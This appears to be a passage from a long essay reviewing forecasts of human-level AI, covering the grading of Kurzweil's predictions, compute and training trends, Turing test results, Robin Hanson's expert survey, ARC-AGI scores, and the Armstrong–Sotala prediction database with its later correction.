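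Armstrong (2013) wanted graders with nothing at stake. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the forecasts into 172 statements and recruited nine assessors, who rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group of volunteers, organised through the website Youtopia, graded the forecasts separately. The programmer Dan Luu later graded a different list, from Wikipedia, that a supporter had cited as proof that Kurzweil was 86 percent accurate.

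| Grader | Forecasts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% | – |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine assessors | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | For 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | – |

In the table, "right" includes the assessors' "weakly true" grades and Kurzweil's own "essentially correct" grades, and "wrong" includes the assessors' "weakly false" grades. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for forecasts he thought were only a few years from coming true, because he had written about decades rather than single years. A grader who holds him to 2009 would mark the same forecasts wrong.

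Much of the remaining gap comes from vague wording. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. Many readers would not call a phone in a pocket embedded. He had also written that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. He considered his forecast of displays that project images onto the eye correct because a few military units and Japanese companies had them. Far more forecasts succeed if one working example is enough than if a product has to be in ordinary use.

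Whether Kurzweil's prediction of translating telephones by the end of 2009 came true depends on how it is interpreted. He noted that none were on sale in June 2009, but he claimed a success because a Spanish–English voice translator for the iPhone appeared that October. A user could talk through such an app to someone standing nearby, which falls short of an ordinary phone call in two languages.

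The way a grader divides up the text also changes the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. Counted as two forecasts, the passage scores 50 percent, although the only surprising part was wrong. Splitting can also lower the score, because if three later statements depend on a first one that fails, one mistake is counted as four. Some assessors may also have been unaware of products that existed.

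Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". The criticism of his self-assessment seems right. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent accuracy was much better than chance, but chance is hard to define here. Nobody had asked other well-informed people in 1999 to make or judge the same forecasts, so we cannot tell from the scores whether Kurzweil knew more than they did.

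The same book's forecasts for 2019 did worse. In 2020 Armstrong collected ratings of 105 statements from more than thirty volunteers, told to ignore the effects of the pandemic. More than half of the ratings were plain "false". The book had based its software forecasts on hardware, yet one reader of the earlier assessment noticed that the misses tended to be about hardware and biology, such as computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, while several software forecasts had only recently come true. These included wide use of neural networks, and glasses that caption speech as people talk.

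Luu's main complaint was that Kurzweil tended to choose the figures that made growth look fastest. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the real annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that it was not accelerating.

These scores provide little direct evidence about 2029. Most of the forecasts concern gadgets, schools and business, and many would succeed or fail together because they depend on the same trend in computing. Checking the quantities in the argument itself is a better test.

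### The price of computing since 2012

Epoch AI looked at 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. That is much slower than the 18 months many people assumed, and the doubling time did not shrink as Kurzweil had expected. The last column of the first table is therefore the most realistic.

Even so, Moravec's hardware forecast for the 2020s held up well. In 2018 NVIDIA sold a card for about $1,000 to $1,200 that could do slightly more than 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the usual 32-bit kind but good enough for most neural networks. Its consumer cards first reached that speed in 32-bit arithmetic in January 2025, at a price of $2,000. Kurzweil had forecast 200 times that speed, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, at an earlier date. The 2025 card fell well short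 of that even in 4-bit arithmetic, the least precise kind it offered.

*B* remains uncertain. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a simulation following the signals of individual neurons would need about 10¹⁸, and many orders of magnitude more if the chemistry inside the neurons mattered. In a 2020 review of the estimation methods for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ was enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software.

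### Training computation

The formula assumes a fixed budget, which turned out to be a bigger mistake than any error in *B*. Moravec knew in 1998 that supercomputers would soon match his estimate of the brain's speed, but he expected their owners to use them for physics. He asked why anyone would occupy a twenty-million-dollar machine with imitating one person when millions of inexpensive people were available.

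Moravec's own paper pointed out that a program, unlike an animal, needs to learn only once, because its makers can then copy it. He imagined factories that would train the robots' software on computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own before sending it out. A company that can sell a trained program to millions of customers can spend far more on training it than any single user would pay for a computer.

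The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, on two cards that cost around $500 each. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. This is a billionfold increase in under thirteen years, or a doubling about every five months. A halving in the price of computation every two and a half years would account for a factor of only about 35 over that period. Most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil had forecast billionfold growth in computation per dollar, but it was the total computation used in training that grew that much, in about half the time he had allowed.

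These totals allow another comparison with the brain. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that does *B* operations a second does 9.5 × 10⁸ × *B* operations by age thirty.

| Brain's speed (operations a second) | Operations in thirty years | Training runs for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 9.5 × 10²² | GPT-3 (2020) took about three times as many |
| 10¹⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 (2023) took about twice as many |
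| 10¹⁸ | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (2025) took about half as many |

If *B* is 10¹⁴, training GPT-3 used more computation than a person's brain does in thirty years, yet GPT-3 could not reliably continue a short story about fruit juice. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which matching the brain's computation is enough. A supporter can reply that evolution has already shaped a child's brain, and that a training run has to make up for this.

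Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built that uncertainty into a 2020 report, the most careful successor to Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations. She considered several possible requirements, from one human lifetime of computation to all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution, and combined them with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms. Her median date for AI that would transform the economy was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. Large errors in *B* hardly mattered in the earlier forecasts, but they matter here because her requirements ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations. At two doublings a year, crossing that range would take 28 years, and no company could keep up that rate for so long.

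### Turing tests up to 2026

For most of Kurzweil's forecast period, the programs that entered Turing tests depended little on computing power. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, most entrants relied on stock replies and changes of subject. Two programs convinced some judges that they were human, but neither result was a sign that human-level AI was near. Elbot, the best Loebner entrant in 2008, convinced 3 of 12 judges in five-minute conversations. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges at the Royal Society in London. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to excuse its ignorance and poor English.

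Language models changed this. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego reported that people who talked to GPT-4 for five minutes judged it to be human 54 percent of the time. They judged actual people to be human 67 percent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22 percent of the time.

Their next experiment, in 2025, was closer to Turing's design. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 percent of its games, so they were right in only 27 percent, far below Turing's 70 percent. The result depended on instructing GPT-4.5 to play a young person who knows internet culture. When the program had only brief instructions, interrogators chose it in 36 percent of games, which would still have met Turing's figure.

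On Turing's terms, machines passed the test about four years before Kurzweil's date. But Kurzweil had chosen the test because he thought only a machine with the full range of human intelligence could pass it, which GPT-4.5 did not have. A short casual chat mostly tests style, and interrogators in the 2025 experiment judged ELIZA to be human slightly more often than the much more capable GPT-4o. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is a better test of what he meant, because a judge with two hours can teach the machine something new, return to it later and look for contradictions.

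## Robin Hanson's estimate of the distance covered

In August 2012 the economist Robin Hanson tried to forecast human-level AI by asking experienced researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own fields had covered in the past twenty years, then extending that rate. This method didn't require estimating the brain's speed or the future price of computers. Most answers were 10 percent or less, which would put human-level AI centuries away.

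Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he recounts going back in 2012 to present a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI, a branch of the field that uses probability theory. The demonstration that impressed him most showed a program describing short videos in sentences. Judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences as true of the video, and 7.9 percent as describing an important event in it. He thought this was good for such a hard problem.

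### The question and the answers

Hanson guessed that the probability-related areas of AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance since about 1992, without noticeably speeding up. A few others at the conference who had twenty years in the field roughly agreed. He then asked specialists he met at conferences and private events, and added their answers to his post until 2017.

In 2013 Hanson clarified that respondents should judge their field as people had understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise a researcher could define the field in hindsight as the topics that had gone well.

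| Year | Respondent | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few colleagues | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
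| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the period began | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
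| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years ago, now beyond it | – |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – |

All four people who saw progress speeding up answered in 2014 or later. Kelley, Kautz and Legault put the change between 2011 and 2013, when deep networks began to win in speech and image recognition. So even this small survey detected the change, though only after it had happened. The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one report of acceleration because it was written before the other three came in.

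Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He said programs still had far to go on deeper question answering, but found relevant facts and web pages far more completely than a person could. AI Impacts lists him without a percentage. His answer describes what people could do with the technology, but does not estimate how much of the distance to human ability "usable" represents.

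### From a percentage to a date

If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in *T* years and keeps the same pace, the remaining time is

wait = T × (1 − f) / f

With *T* = 20 and *f* = 0.10, the wait is 20 × 0.90 / 0.10 = 180 years. The last column of the table gives the wait if the rate of progress had been doubling every decade and continued to.

| Covered in 20 years | Remaining wait at a constant rate | Remaining wait if the rate doubles every decade |
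|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 30 years |
| 5% | 380 years | 39 years |
| 1% | 1,980 years | 62 years |

If the pace doubles every decade, the 10 percent answer breaks down into 3.3 percentage points in the first decade and 6.7 in the second. The next three decades would add 13.3, 26.7 and 53.3 points, taking the total past 100 just before the end of the third. The assumption about pace matters more than the answers do, because with doubling, a field that has covered 1 percent of the distance would need only about three times as long to finish as one that has covered 20 percent.

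Mitchell, Shanahan and Hanson's colleagues had seen no acceleration, so they would have rejected the last column as a description of the past. But the forecast is just as sensitive to acceleration that starts later. If a field covered 10 percent of the distance at a steady pace until 2012, and its pace then began doubling every decade, the remaining 90 percent would take about 38 years.

In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy of simulated human brains, Hanson used the constant rate to estimate that ordinary AI software would take two to four centuries to reach human level. This range follows from the answers of 10 and 5 percent. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. Mitchell's answer alone gives the same year, 380 years after 2012.

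Predicting when human-level AI will arrive from progress in separate fields requires another assumption. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median field reached human level. Hanson expected it to take longer, because a broadly capable machine would need human ability in most fields. Either assumption could fail if one method improved many fields at once, or if human-level AI needed a field that did not exist yet.

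### Hanson's case for asking about the past

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson explained why he trusted these answers more than the dates researchers give when asked directly. He said that people thinking about something distant and abstract tend to apply a simple theory and ignore the messy details. They say they will have a happy marriage, for example, but when asked whether their present relationship will go well next week, they think of everything that still has to be worked out. Similarly, a researcher who has spent twenty years on a problem remembers the obstacles nobody has overcome.

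The method has advantages over asking experts for a date. Experts report what they have seen, and the rule about the field's earlier definition stops them from counting only the successes. It also gives a forecaster an outside view based on AI's record. But Hanson said that past experience is relevant only while a field's problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar.

AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers allows a partial check of Hanson's estimate. AI Impacts asked the researchers how much of the distance to human level their field had covered since they entered it. It then extrapolated 107 of the answers, assuming a constant rate of progress and leaving out fields already at human level.

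| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 years |

Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years' experience, and experience explains part of the difference. The survey also asked directly when machines would have an even chance of reaching human level. The median answer was 2056, the same year as the extrapolation. So asking researchers about past progress did not by itself produce later dates than asking for a date, although other wordings of the direct question gave less consistent results. Hanson's estimate of a much longer wait seems to be due mainly to the people he asked.

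Experienced researchers may give lower figures because they have seen earlier waves of excitement fade. But if most of the progress is recent, they are also averaging a fast period with a slow one, while someone who entered in 2011 has seen only the fast period. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said that progress in their field was speeding up. Which group to trust depends on whether the faster pace was temporary, and we can't tell that from their answers.

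### Objections to the estimate

Hanson's sample was tiny, about fifteen people he happened to meet. Open Philanthropy includes his survey among those whose participants were not selected by objective criteria. The answers also cover the field very unevenly, with two from constraint specialists and none from anyone working mainly on deep learning. Meese studies human vision, so his 5 percent may refer to understanding the eye and brain rather than building a program that sees.

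Nobody defined the scale, and a larger sample would not fix that. Faltings and Kautz thought that programs had reached human level twenty years earlier in constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that meets a set of conditions, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said 10 percent. The topics overlap heavily, so the three probably had different ideas of what human ability includes. A program can be far better than anyone at solving a timetable once somebody has written down the conditions, but still be unable to find out those conditions from the teachers. On language, Cardie's 20 percent implies 80 more years at a constant rate, while Kautz's 10 percent implies 180.

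Even a well-defined scale can mislead if progress on it is exponential. Suppose someone has $1,000 and wants a million, and the savings grow by 10 percent a year. After 48 years they reach about $100,000, a tenth of the way. Hanson's formula predicts that the rest will take more than four centuries, but the saver becomes a millionaire in another 24 years, because $100,000 is already two thirds of the way there on a logarithmic scale.

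Researchers' estimates of the total distance can also grow as they learn more about the problem. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each solved challenge reveals more of what human-level AI involves, so the estimated distance remaining barely shrinks as the field advances. If that is right, researchers in 2012 underestimated the total distance, and extrapolating their answers would give dates that are too early.

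Progress at a constant rate could also require growing effort. If a field covered 5 percent of the distance while Moore's law multiplied computing power by about a thousand, covering the remaining 95 percent at the same rate would take nineteen more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10⁵⁷. Multiplying the computation used to train the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 by that factor gives about 5 × 10⁷⁴ operations. Ajeya Cotra's largest estimate of the computation required, based on evolution, was about 10⁴¹ operations.

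Evolution produced human intelligence, so it is very hard to believe that AI would need 10³³ times as much computation as evolution used. More plausibly, later increases in computing bring more progress than earlier ones, in which case the constant-rate dates are far too late. Hanson has himself suggested, much as Legg did, that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms, which weakens the possible defense that computing power is not what holds AI back.

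### His later forecasts

After AlphaGo's victories, Hanson still said in the 2019 interview that AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. He agreed that AlphaGo was a large jump, but thought computing had produced jumps of that size for seventy years. In his view, most innovation consists of many small improvements. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He also thought that human intelligence depends on a great many specialised tools, so he did not expect one discovery to provide most of it.

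After GPT-3 appeared, Hanson's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" that it would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. In 1983, impressive demonstrations had convinced him that it was close, and he left graduate school for Silicon Valley. He wrote that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and that he had learned not to trust his sense of how far away human-level AI was. The 2150 date is earlier than his estimate of two to four centuries implies, partly because it includes brain simulations, which he thought slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

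Hanson lost a bet that OpenAI's GPT line would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus resolved its question on the bet, *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), against him. The loss shows that he underestimated demand for the technology, on the kind of economic measure he prefers, but it doesn't refute his date for human-level AI.

In the later post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson predicted that AI would take decades to have a large economic effect, such as a noticeable change in economic growth or in the share of people who work. The first "GPT" in the title stands for "general purpose technology". Steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades because businesses had to reorganise around them. This forecast differs from the one in 2012. Higher test scores would not prove it wrong, because companies could take a long time to make use of machines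 that already match people at most intellectual work.

### Analogical reasoning since 2012

A more direct way to check the 2012 method is to compare its projections with the current state of each field. At a constant rate of progress, analogical reasoning would have covered 8.5 percent of the distance by 2026, language about 33 percent, and robotic grasping less than 2 percent. Nobody can measure those percentages, but large errors should still be visible.

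Mitchell had studied analogy with letter puzzles. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? Most people answer "ijl", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as college students on a set of such puzzles. The following year Martha Lewis and Mitchell extended the experiment to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), their 136 human participants did significantly better than all three models. The models got much worse when the researchers rearranged the alphabet, which suggests that they relied partly on familiar sequences. Webb's group replied that GPT-4 could solve the rearranged puzzles if allowed to write and run code, so its main difficulty might have been counting positions.

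Analogies between stories were also hard for those models. In one test based on 340 pairs of analogous stories, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude performed close to random guessing when they had to choose from the full collection. All of these models are now several generations old.

A newer series of tests covers abstract reasoning more broadly. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

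| Test | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020 contest) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, April 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Google announced the 77 percent score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published the other later scores in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

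ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to discover the goal by trying things, and wasted moves lower the score. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra's score depends heavily on the software around the model. It scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models.

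High accuracy on such puzzles can also overstate a model's grasp of the idea behind them. In 2025 Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rule they had used to solve a simpler set of grid puzzles. Some models matched human accuracy when they received the grids as text, but they stated the intended rule less often than people did and relied more on superficial features, such as the numbers used for the colours.

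Even so, a field that had covered only 8.5 percent of the distance should not produce results like these. Hanson's rule was to judge the field as people saw it twenty years before the survey. Letter puzzles and matching stories are much closer to that field than games without instructions are, even if the makers of ARC-AGI introduced harder versions because the earlier ones had missed part of human reasoning. The rule prevents both sceptics and optimists from changing the goal later.

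### Language and robotic grasping since the survey

Progress on language has also been much faster than Cardie's rate, as results on the Winograd sentences and newer common-sense tests show. Large language models improved translation, analogies and programming, which counts against Hanson's expectation that many separate tools would improve slowly.

Dollar's low estimate for grasping has held up better, although he was right that progress had sped up. In a contest Amazon held in 2015, the winning robot took 10 of 12 requested items from a shelf in twenty minutes. The 2016 winner picked about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person. In 2019 Jeffrey Mahler and colleagues at Berkeley reported that a robot trained on millions of simulated grasps could empty bins of unfamiliar objects at more than 300 an hour, succeeding in more than 95 percent of its attempts.

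Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, in May 2025. The company said Vulcan could handle about 75 percent of the kinds of items Amazon stocked, about as fast as its employees, and signaled for a person's help with the rest.

Picking up an item and putting it in a container uses only a small part of what a hand can do. People also fold cloth, fasten buttons and turn objects around in their fingers, and robots remain much less reliable at such work. Household jobs also require doing many steps in a row without a serious mistake. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge tested programs on 50 such jobs in a simulated home, and the winner scored 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

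## Ninety-five dated predictions and what they showed about reliability

Hanson's respondents judged past progress. The same year, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined people's published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates varied widely, and about a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The paper's most damaging claim, that experts' dates looked just like non-experts' dates, resulted from a spreadsheet error that Katja Grace reported in 2016.

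### The database

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. They collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, and 95 of them included a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Some people had named a year, others had given a range, and a few had dated something more or less capable than a person. Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year so that he could compare them. His post *AI timeline prediction data* lists the rules he used:

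- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction combined several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster dated only a partial AI, or one smarter than people, he used that date without adjusting it.

These rules left a good deal to his judgement. For example, I. J. Good forecast in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Taking 2000 as the predicted date gives a wait of 35 years, but reading the forecast as a range from 1965 to 2000 gives a midpoint of 1982, a wait of 17 years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the similar example of "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". The midpoint rule can put these fifty years apart, although the speakers probably mean much the same thing.

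Armstrong published the spreadsheet and encouraged readers to choose their own years. It includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

### Dates 16 to 25 years ahead

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the non-expert ones (39 percent). Fifteen of the 95 had failed by 2012, and these showed a similar pattern.

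The other dates were widely scattered. Gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were common, and seven predictions were for years after 2100. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2014 that even without those seven, the expert dates had a standard deviation of 26 years. Armstrong and Sotala considered this spread strong evidence that the experts were not forecasting well. If people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, their training can't explain those conclusions.

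One popular explanation for the cluster is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" can claim to be working on something important, with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala thought the data gave weak support for the cluster itself, but it could also have causes unrelated to self-interest. The median date in the database was 2030, a round number that was 18 to 25 years away for the many forecasters writing between 2005 and 2012. The midpoint rule can also turn a prediction of "within forty years" into a prediction of twenty years.

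Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another explanation, the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed in 2007. It holds that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have fallen that close by chance if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it.

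AI Impacts also tested the law by correlating predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were about 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 60-year-old a wait of twenty, so the predicted wait would get shorter with age. The correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

### Why experts were likely to do badly

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to distrust experts' predicted dates before they looked at any data. Besides the lack of feedback, they pointed to research showing that experts do best on repeated tasks, especially ones they can break into parts and check objectively. Predicting human-level AI is a unique task involving a machine that nobody had built or knew how to build. The only clearly favourable feature they found was that everyone expects some errors.

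A forecaster can partly make up for this by splitting the problem into parts or publishing intermediate predictions, as Shane Legg did. An explicit model also helps, because simple formulas built from experts' own criteria often predict better than the experts do. But a surprising number of forecasters in the database did none of this, and some relied entirely on their feelings.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning steady work with enough money and people, from insight. People can predict grind fairly well. Managers often make good estimates for projects they are not directly involved in, and video games tend to come out late but rarely extremely late. Predicting when an insight will come is as hard as predicting when an open conjecture will be proved. AI researchers may not even know which insights they are missing, whereas a conjecture is stated precisely. The arrival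 of AI would be easier to predict if any one of several discoveries could lead to it, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming so.

John McCarthy made much the same point in a 1977 interview that Muehlhauser quotes. He thought AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and expected it to take between five and 500 years.

Armstrong and Sotala found that people who forecast from computing power often gave no reason to think that steady work would be enough. They thought that supporters of brain simulation were among the few who had made a convincing case that it would be. Brain simulation has advanced far less since 2012 than language models have. A good argument that a project needs only steady work doesn't show that it will succeed first.

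### The misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did record how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with labels such as "outside view", "causal model" and "expert authority". The number of predictions labelled "expert authority" was 62, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had counted as expert. Sotala suggested that they must have misread the label, and he and Armstrong both accepted the correction.

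"Expert authority" seems to have meant either that an expert had given an opinion without further reasons or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued from trends in computing could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article with the forecast that Minsky denied making, was in the expert group, while Marcus Hutter, who studies the theory of general AI, was in the non-expert group.

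Grace saw only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95 predictions, but she thought the groups were too mixed for readers to learn much about experts from the result. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the original claim because it appeared before the correction.

The mistake means that the comparison had not tested whether experts were better forecasters. Armstrong then made a new comparison using AI Impacts' edited version of the data, which sorts people by their work. AGI researchers are those trying to build artificial general intelligence, while most other AI researchers work on narrower problems. The last column of the table, from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, gives the median year from which people seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

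| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now look quite different, although the medians are based on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict a wait of 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. But among the other AI researchers, only slightly more predictions fall in that range than beyond 75 years, so the tendency was mainly among AGI researchers and futurists.

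### Earlier, later and failed predictions

AI Impacts edited the 95 predictions down to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that were not really about human-level AI, and some predictions that came from biased sampling. It also added a few that Wang and Potter had missed. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, and the dates still varied widely.

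Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. AI Impacts found that the share of people predicting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods, which could easily be chance. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the data can't show what forecasters have "always" said. The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic. All six put AI less than 30 years away, the overall median, and the probability of that happening by chance is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent.

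AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains another problem with the comparison with failed predictions. A prediction can have failed by 2012 only if its date has passed, so old predictions with short waits are overrepresented among the failures. If equal numbers of people in 1985, 1995 and 2005 had predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, the failures by 2012 would include twice as many ten-year predictions as twenty-year ones, and no thirty-year ones.

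| Year of prediction | Ten years | Twenty years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Failed | Failed | Open in 2012 |
| 1995 | Failed | Open in 2012 | Open in 2012 |
| 2005 | Open in 2012 | Open in 2012 | Open in 2012 |

In a hypothetical set of predictions by people whose habits never changed, two thirds of the failures have ten-year waits and none have thirty-year waits. So if the real failed predictions look like the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, earlier and later forecasters probably had different habits. That undermines their inference that recent predictions are likely to share the errors of the failed ones. But fifteen failures are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

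### Who publishes a date

People who expect AI soon are more likely to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that they have a more surprising claim to make and a more urgent reason to discuss the consequences. The way people collect predictions can add to the bias. Suppose ten authors write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may have no reason to, so someone searching the books will find only the early dates. The original database similarly recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitchell Kapor as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

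AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who respond even if they have no exciting prediction to make. The surveys gave later median dates, and a very rough estimate puts the difference at less than a decade.

Optimists are also more likely to enter the field, because a student who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this could account for up to about two decades of difference between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. But AGI researchers may also have known something the others did not, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

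The predictions were not very independent either. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 in the edited set came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, and 18 were by futurists who knew each other from 1990s mailing lists or corresponded with people on them. The other 23 came from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, mostly for a website MIRI had created. MIRI had also commissioned the search, and Muehlhauser thought people with different contacts might have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

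All this makes the database a poor guide to what AI researchers as a whole believed. To correct for the selection, a reader in 2012 should have moved the typical predicted date perhaps ten or twenty years later.

### Michie's survey and the early optimists

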